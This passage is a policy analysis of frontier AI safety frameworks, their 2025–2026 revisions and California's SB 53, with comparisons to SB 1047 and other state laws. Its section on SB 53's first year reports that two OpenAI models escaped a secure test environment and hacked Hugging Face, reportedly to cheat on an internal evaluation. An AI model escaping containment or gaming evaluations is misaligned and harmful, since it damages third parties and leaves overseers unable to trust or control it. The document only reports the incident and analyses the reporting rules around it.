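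Companies' own reports are a weak substitute for outside checks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as published and "substantially implemented", based on the company's answers to a survey. Eight months later, the same institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that outsiders check compliance, and reports that by May 2025 only a few companies, including Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42, had promised to commission such reviews.

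### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect two weeks after the veto, still included the company's promise to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards.

Anthropic made smaller changes in 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed the security standard for its next level, AI Safety Level 3, to exclude sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main dangers at this level would come from many people misusing the model rather than from one employee stealing it. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first had to apply it.

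The large change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. In the version of July 2026, it promises to delay a model in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that it is well ahead and that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
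- It has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards. Anthropic would then delay until its own were at least as good.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

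Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) also gave three practical reasons. First, its tests had given ambiguous results. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial took so much time that more powerful models were available by the end. Second, the company expected that it could not achieve the strongest security levels without help from governments. Third, it wrote that discussions of AI safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

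The first of these reasons partly vindicates Representative Lofgren, who had argued in the summer of 2024 that nobody had reliable tests for dangerous capabilities. The reasoning about competitors vindicates Senator Wiener, who had warned that summer that voluntary commitments might change under competitive pressure. Anthropic's complaint about Washington is the most awkward for SB 1047's opponents, who had cited companies' commitments as a reason for California not to act. Anthropic was now citing the lack of government action as a reason for committing to less.

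In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy's lead author pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that the company had let people believe it was binding itself to pause. Legislators who read the earlier policy in 2024 could easily have believed this.

Anthropic's new policy weakened some commitments but lowered none of the company's existing protections, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Those protections include filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic introduced when it activated AI Safety Level 3 in May 2025. The new policy also requires a public report every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports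 with almost no redactions, and they may publish their disagreements. About once a year, another outsider must check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. These checks resemble the annual audits in SB 1047, which were the part of the final bill that most worried Anthropic's chief executive.

Anthropic replaced a firm promise about its future actions with more disclosure of its current practices. Outsiders can judge the company better as a result, but they can no longer hold it to that promise.

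### Rival clauses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had introduced a condition about competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Its 2023 framework had allowed release only at a risk score of "medium" or below. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI instead promises not to deploy a model with High capabilities until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model with Critical capabilities also needs such safeguards during development. The new rule sets no maximum risk score for release, although OpenAI also assigned the scores under the old rule.

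In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its explanation of the revision, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

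Under those conditions, the clause does not let OpenAI simply copy the least careful company. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them, and it is easy to be safer than a competitor with no safeguards. The company presented the clause as a response to changes in the industry.

OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of its main risk categories. It made testing whether a model could spread disinformation optional rather than compulsory, according to Fortune (2025). But it added reports on how well its safeguards work, alongside its existing reports on what its models can do.

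Google DeepMind's revisions mostly added to its framework. The original version of May 2024 already included conditions for halting development or deployment. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September it added the risks that a model might manipulate people on a large scale or resist human control. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had also sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment.

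In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* raised the company's security standard for misuse risks to include protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis. Anthropic had loosened its standard on insiders a year earlier. The same analysis calls Google's new governance section "thin" and notes that the framework still relies mainly on the company's own judgment.

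SB 1047 would not have prevented every change of this kind, because its standard of reasonable care depended partly on what competitors did. If all the leading developers had loosened their protocols together, each would still have matched industry practice, though that would not have been a complete defence.

### Had the leading companies retreated by 2026?

The harshest general assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

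Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason to treat the grades with caution, since they depend on the reviewers' standards. It casts less doubt on the finding about pauses, because Anthropic and OpenAI announced their changes themselves.

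The number of companies with a written rule on pausing rose for a time. METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the twelve frameworks in March 2025 and in nine that December. But these totals count firm promises and heavily qualified ones equally. OpenAI is included in both, although it added its clause about competitors between the two counts.

Companies have also shown restraint when no commitment still in force clearly required it. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. A company may still act carefully after weakening its commitments, but the public then has to rely on its judgment in each case.

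The restraint and the later revisions are ambiguous evidence about self-regulation, because California began requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework on 1 January 2026. The companies prepared separate documents to meet this and other new laws. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December, the day before the California law took effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while the company keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic divided its documents in a similar way.

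The best test of purely voluntary commitments is therefore the fifteen months from the veto to the end of 2025, though companies knew during that period that binding rules were coming in California and Europe. The Future of Life Institute noted that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some improvements that look voluntary may have been early compliance with those rules.

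### The federal programmes after the election

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the mandatory reporting that opponents of SB 1047 had cited as proof that the federal government was acting.

Wiener's worry about a repeal proved justified, as did the California Chamber of Commerce's answer that the state could still legislate in 2025. But the new California law did not take effect until 2026, so for almost a year neither the federal government nor California required developers to report their tests for catastrophic risk. The White House commitments survived, as Wang and colleagues observed, because Trump had revoked only the order, but the officials who had obtained the commitments had left.

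AISI lasted longer, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its mission. It would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and make voluntary agreements with developers. But the department now put more emphasis on American competitiveness, on assessing foreign models and on resisting foreign regulation that it considered burdensome. The cooperation that SIIA and CTA had praised continued in part, though CAISI had no more power than AISI to stop a release.

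The three bills that Jason Kwon of OpenAI had cited all failed to pass before Congress's term ended in January 2025, so their sponsors had to start again.

### Attempts to stop the states

In 2025, some Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of federal preemption, under which federal law displaces state law, tried again late in the year through the annual defence bill and failed.

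On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some federal money for broadband. He also asked his advisers to propose a single national framework for Congress to enact. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so California's law took effect three weeks later. Anthropic still listed it among its legal obligations in July 2026.

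The trade associations could say they had always wanted a single national framework, but by the end of 2025 the administration had done more to restrain state AI safety rules than to write federal ones.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with additional safeguards, within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used its powers over exports and cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

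The suspension supports Kwon's claim that federal agencies could deal with AI as a matter of national security. It was also more drastic than anything California's Attorney General could have done alone under SB 1047, which would have required a court order to stop a release. But other developers cannot learn from the suspension of one model what tests to run or what safeguards would be enough, and the department acted only after Anthropic had released the model publicly.

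## How SB 53 made companies' own frameworks legally binding

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Each company still decides most of what its framework contains. But if it breaks its own rules, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, which none of the voluntary commitments had carried.

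### What Newsom's advisers concluded

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group that Newsom announced with the veto, published its conclusions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state draws on developers' knowledge of their own technology but gives outsiders the means to check developers' claims.

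Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis". The group defined evidence broadly to include simulations, forecasts and the history of other industries, as well as harms that had already happened. It pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

The group found that, even since its draft report in March, evidence had grown that models could help novices make weapons of mass destruction and that developers could lose control of the models. Much of this evidence came from the companies. OpenAI had written in April that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Both companies had measured their models against thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so part of the case for a law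 came from voluntary testing.

Tobacco was the group's starkest example of what can go wrong when an industry controls the evidence about its products. Cigarette makers knew from their own research that smoking was harmful but paid for campaigns to cast doubt on this. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet, and weak federal regulation then displaced stronger efforts by the states. The group concluded that the public should not have to depend on a company for information about the dangers of its products, though it did not accuse AI companies of having motives like those of the cigarette makers.

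Bommasani and colleagues gave AI companies some credit for publishing safety frameworks, but wrote that "only time will bear out" whether real accountability would follow. They worried that competition might discourage companies from taking part, and wanted policies to make developers follow their stated practices. They also cited a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about their efforts to reduce them.

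They also did not think publication was enough. They warned of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real improvement, and called for assessments by outsiders with no commercial ties to the developer. They also noticed a gap in whistleblower law. Many statutes protect only employees who report illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

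The group's main proposals were public disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53 includes all of these except a requirement for outside assessment.

### How the bill changed in 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and reworked it to follow the group's findings. The July version required large developers to describe their testing and safeguards "in specific detail", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee added annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. It also added a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to be able to.

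Senator Scott Wiener again presented the bill as a way to turn voluntary practices into legal duties. His office said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made commitments on safety testing and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". That description fits SB 53 better than it fitted SB 1047, which went well beyond what companies had promised. But SB 53 does not require a framework to include one important promise from the Seoul commitments, that the company will not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its own thresholds.

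Lawmakers cut the bill back in early September. A second analysis of that month, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributes the changes to an effort to meet opponents' concerns. The amendments:

- removed the audits
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
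- took away the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- made companies' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally confidential instead of public

A few changes since July made the bill stricter. Lawmakers lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50. They also added the words "comply with" to the duty to write, implement and publish a framework, which removed any doubt that a company must do what its framework says.

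The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September, 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that when Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". A year earlier, Wiener had complained that the governor's office would not engage with him.

### The signing message and the veto message

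Newsom's main objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. The new law has the same computing threshold, does not cover small models, and does not distinguish between a model used in a hospital and one used in a shop. Newsom did not discuss any of this in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025).

Newsom had also feared that SB 1047 would give the public "a false sense of security". He now wrote that Californians could have "greater confidence" in how companies develop frontier models, although SB 53 requires considerably less of those companies.

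Newsom's explanation was that the working group had given the state "a roadmap" for regulation, which answers his complaint about missing evidence. But SB 53 was also a much milder bill, which one leading developer supported and several former opponents no longer openly fought, and that probably made a difference too.

Newsom emphasized federal action more than he had in 2024. He described the law as a response to the lack of national standards and asked the legislature to align it with federal standards if Congress or the administration adopted any that were at least as protective. As in the veto message, he did not mention the companies' frameworks or their voluntary commitments.

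The legislature cited companies' voluntary frameworks as grounds for passing SB 53 in 2025. In the findings that open the law, it stated that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice, but that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. In 2024, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had cited voluntary commitments as grounds for rejecting a law.

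### Which developers and risks the law covers

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties, and all its civil penalties, apply only to large frontier developers.

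Revenue is an imperfect measure of who can afford safety work. A startup with $5 billion from investors and almost no sales would be exempt from the main duties, no matter how powerful its model was.

SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. SB 1047's definition of critical harm set a lower damage threshold, $500 million, and covered other grave harms through a catch-all that SB 53 lacks.

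### The duty to publish a framework and follow it

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the law's term for a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards it applies
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
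- its use of outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- how it responds to serious incidents
- how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight

As the committee describes it, the law requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It does not require any particular answer, so a company that uses no outside assessors could probably comply by saying so. Developers must review their frameworks every year, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

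Developers must also publish a transparency report, which can be a model card, by the time they release each new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow its framework.

This rule addresses the late and missing reports of 2025. If it had applied then, and if the models were above the computing threshold, Google could not lawfully have released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and xAI could not have released Grok 4 without publishing any. Google had called its release "experimental", and the law exempts access that a developer gives mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate a model, but a free public release would be hard to fit into that exemption.

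SB 53 separately bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban can also cover statements made outside the framework, such as in a blog post or an interview.

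### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. Under SB 1047, a theft that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm could have required a report within 72 hours, even if no harm followed.

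A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. This applies only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Senator Scott Wiener's office called this requirement the first of its kind in the world, and gave the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards are working.

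Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law exempts these summaries and individual incident reports from public records requests.

SB 53's whistleblower rules close the gap the working group had found. Breaking a framework is now illegal, so an employee who reports a breach to the Attorney General is reporting a violation of the law. Covered employees can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has followed its framework. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would have added no protection for such warnings. But the rules cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed a danger would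 have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

### What SB 53 left out of SB 1047

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Follow your own framework |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
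| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Signed statement of compliance | Every year | None |
| Checks on customers of large computing clusters | Required | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of safety incidents |
| Maximum main penalty | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of computing power | $1 million per violation |
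| Harm needed for that penalty? | Yes, or an imminent risk | No |

The biggest loss from SB 1047 was the duty of reasonable care, which would have let a court find a developer's precautions inadequate even if the developer had followed its plan perfectly. SB 53 gives courts no such standard. It also doesn't expressly authorize the Attorney General to seek an injunction against an unsafe release, although other laws may.

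### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, just after the amendments. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other leading developers already followed. It also wrote that without the bill, competition might lead companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Wiener had made much the same argument to investors the year before.

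Anthropic also contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Amodei told KQED that having to comply with "all these precise tests" would have been too rigid in such a fast-moving field. That criticism fits the early versions of SB 1047 better than the final one, which let developers choose their own tests. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, Wiener's original bill would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities.

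Anthropic thought SB 53 should eventually go further. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to have the power to update the rules.

The California Chamber of Commerce had told Newsom in September 2024 that it would support a bill the following year, perhaps one built on federal standards. The Chamber, CCIA and another trade group, TechNet, then opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it further. In the long extract from their letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, they accepted that there would be rules and objected to the details, without arguing that voluntary commitments made a law unnecessary. They called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive, asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and wanted the law to make clear that a developer is not responsible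 for a model that someone else has substantially modified.

They also complained that the revenue threshold would miss small companies with powerful models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The working group had likewise cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, because small organisations can build influential and risky models. SB 53 used such a threshold to spare startups, which had been one of the main demands of SB 1047's opponents.

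The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed SB 53 outright. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had all campaigned or written against SB 1047, but none of them is listed as a supporter or opponent of SB 53 in the committee's September list. They may still have opposed it, since companies can leave opposition to their trade associations or lobby in private. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

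### OpenAI's request to count other agreements as compliance

OpenAI argued in its 2024 letter that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier AI. In a letter to Newsom of 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), it instead asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or had made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

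Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, noted that the company had announced it would sign the European code and had agreed to let CAISI, the renamed AISI, evaluate its models for national security risks. He argued that federal agencies could run tests that "a state simply cannot do", because they have access to sensitive information and the right expertise. OpenAI (2025) warned in an accompanying post that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

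In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 cited voluntary agreements as a reason not to have a state law. Lehane instead accepted that California might have one and asked that the state treat the agreements as compliance with it.

But Lehane's wording would have rewarded companies for signing an agreement, whether or not they kept it. The agreement with CAISI was voluntary and covered only testing, so it could not replace a published framework, incident reports or whistleblower protection. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds's critical reply to the letter, adds that the European code mostly directs information to regulators and customers and treats public disclosure as optional. A company could therefore have met California's duty to inform the public by informing officials in Brussels instead.

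Lawmakers granted only a small part of the request. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules, but only for incident reporting and only if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this alternative breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standards. The European code does not qualify. The rest of SB 53 applies except where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

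### One developer under four sets of rules

For example, suppose a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million on computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It publishes a framework that covers every required subject but commits it to very little. It then skips a test it had committed to run, and someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe that the test would probably have helped prevent.

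The table shows what the state could have done at each stage, assuming that there was no imminent danger before the catastrophe, that the breach of the framework counts as a second violation, and that computing power was the developer's only cost apart from labour.

| | Weak framework | Broken framework | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 bill | Up to $20 million | Up to $60 million | Same maximums, since penalties did not depend on harm |
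| Anthropic's 2024 proposal | No action over the contents | State could act | Liability for the harm, with the weak framework counting against the developer |
| SB 1047, final text | No main penalty; injunction if the danger was serious enough | The same | Up to $20 million, then $60 million, plus damages |
| SB 53 | Nothing | Up to $1 million | Nothing extra for the harm itself |

Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, the state could have penalised the weak framework at once, because a safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance against unreasonable risks. The final version postponed the main penalties until someone had been harmed or was about to be. SB 53 lets the Attorney General penalise a company for breaking its own framework before any harm occurs, but the penalties are far smaller than those in SB 1047.

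A $1 million penalty is half a percent of what this developer spent on computing power, and less than 0.2 percent of the previous year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. The total could be higher, since SB 53 does not define how to count violations, and a court might treat each skipped test as a separate violation. The developer might owe another $1 million if it had falsely claimed to follow its framework, and another if it did not report the catastrophe. Even so, a company in a hurry to release a model could treat these sums as a minor expense.

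Victims of a catastrophe could still sue for negligence under ordinary law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Showing that the company had ignored its own published framework would presumably help their case. But SB 53 adds no liability of its own, as Wiener's office acknowledged.

SB 53 therefore resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal without the liability rules, which Anthropic had hoped would give companies a reason to write good plans. SB 53 requires companies to follow the plans they publish, but it does nothing about plans that are weak from the start, a danger Amodei had raised with Newsom in 2024.

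### Can a company lower its own legal duty?

The main objection to SB 53 is that a company's legal duties depend on how much it promises. A developer that promises to stop training at a clear threshold breaks the law if it continues, while one that says it will "consider" stopping can hardly break the law. A cautious lawyer might well advise a company to promise as little as possible, and in vague terms.

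Companies can also change their promises later. Anthropic replaced its firm commitment to pause with much narrower ones in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. A company could make the same change to the framework it publishes under the law, as long as it explained why. The 30-day deadline for publishing changes may even let it loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and announce the change afterwards. The transparency report due at release would limit this somewhat, because it must summarise what the company did to follow its framework.

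Some developers keep their legal documents separate from their broader policies. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks as California's law defines them, according to CIO Dive, while its Preparedness Framework goes further. This separation may be reasonable, since a legal document has to follow the statute's definitions, but it also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the Attorney General may not be able to enforce. The ban on misleading statements reduces this problem because it covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. It would not help if a company described its practices accurately and then openly changed them.

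Bommasani and colleagues expected publicity to push companies towards better practices. If all developers have to disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company with poor measures will attract scrutiny, which may lead to a "race to the top". Companies' behaviour so far gives this expectation only limited support. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published commitments that partly depended on what competitors did, and they kept those conditions despite public criticism. The working group also intended outsiders to verify what companies disclosed, which SB 53 does not require.

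A more convincing defence of SB 53 is that it prevents developers from quietly abandoning their frameworks. Before 2026, a developer under pressure from a rival could publish a strict framework, ignore it and face at most bad publicity if anyone found out. Now it has to follow the framework or change it, and it must publicly explain any material change. An employee who works on these risks and sees the company ignore its framework without changing it can go to the Attorney General with legal protection. These requirements mainly address broken promises, so they help much less when a company promised little in the first place.

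SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the contents of companies' frameworks, and adding one would require new legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. These recommendations are limited to which models and developers the law should cover, and only the legislature can adopt them.

### The first year in force

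SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI and OpenAI were among the companies that prepared frameworks for it. The most serious known test of its incident rules came that July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation.

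It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this. Accounts of the incident mention no deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument for a duty to report is that the models subverted the company's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. But under that provision, the models must also have deceived the developer, and the incident must have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both points are open to dispute. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly anyway.

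A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Willing (2026) reports that the company wanted "compatible" state laws that could eventually form the basis of a national framework, in *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*.

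Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller competitors would find it harder to pay for the extra staff and technology, but he added that the protections might still be necessary. His worry would apply mainly if lawmakers extended the new duties to smaller developers, since SB 53 reserves its most demanding rules for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

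From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. These summaries will provide official information about how well the law is working, but they will be anonymous, so readers may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies were involved. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties.

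Newsom has since signed another bill, SB 813, that takes up the idea of outside assessment. It creates a system of independent organisations to assess the safety of AI models, under rules about their expertise, methods and independence, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. McNerney, the bill's author, said it codified one of the working group's main recommendations. But the system is voluntary, so developers can decline an assessment.

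### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law reduced the maximum for a first violation to $1 million, the same as California's.

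Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years before audits would have begun under the provision that California's lawmakers deleted.

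## Did voluntary frameworks preempt binding law in this case?

By the summer of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI safety laws. Voluntary frameworks therefore did not permanently prevent binding law, but they may have delayed or weakened it.

Preemption by self-regulation occurs when voluntary industry measures prevent, delay or weaken a binding law that would otherwise have been made. For this to have happened to SB 1047, someone with power over the bill must have acted differently because of companies' safety frameworks. The existence of the frameworks and the bill's failure are not enough to show this. Preemption does not require bad faith, since a framework that a company wrote for sincere reasons can still persuade people that a law is unnecessary.

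### What does not count

Federal preemption of state law is a separate matter, but it could also lead to voluntary frameworks taking the place of binding law. It generally requires an act of Congress, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out, despite President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers of a proposed federal framework warned that Congress might displace state laws before the federal system had the tests and qualified assessors it needed. Until then, the public would rely largely on what companies chose to do.

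Ordinary lobbying does not count as preemption either, because a company can warn a governor about lost jobs and tax revenue whether or not it has any safety practices. When a lobbyist cites a voluntary pledge, as the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition did, the question is whether the lobbying would have failed without it.

Voluntary practice can also help a law pass by giving legislators a text to work from and some evidence that companies can bear the cost. This is codification, and the same framework can lead to both codification and preemption. If legislators only copy what companies already do, the law may pass more easily but demand less than it otherwise would have.

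### The economics of heading off a law

Economists developed the theory of preemption in studies of pollution. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that people campaign for a law only if they expect its benefits to outweigh the time, money and organisation required. Companies can therefore deter a campaign by making voluntary improvements that leave less for a law to add.

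Suppose, for example, that a law on factory emissions would be worth $30 million to the people living nearby, and that campaigning for it would cost them $10 million. They would gain $20 million overall, so they campaign. Now suppose the factories first make voluntary cuts worth $21 million to the residents. A law would add only $9 million, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the residents do not campaign. The factories have avoided the stricter law by providing 70% of its benefit voluntarily.

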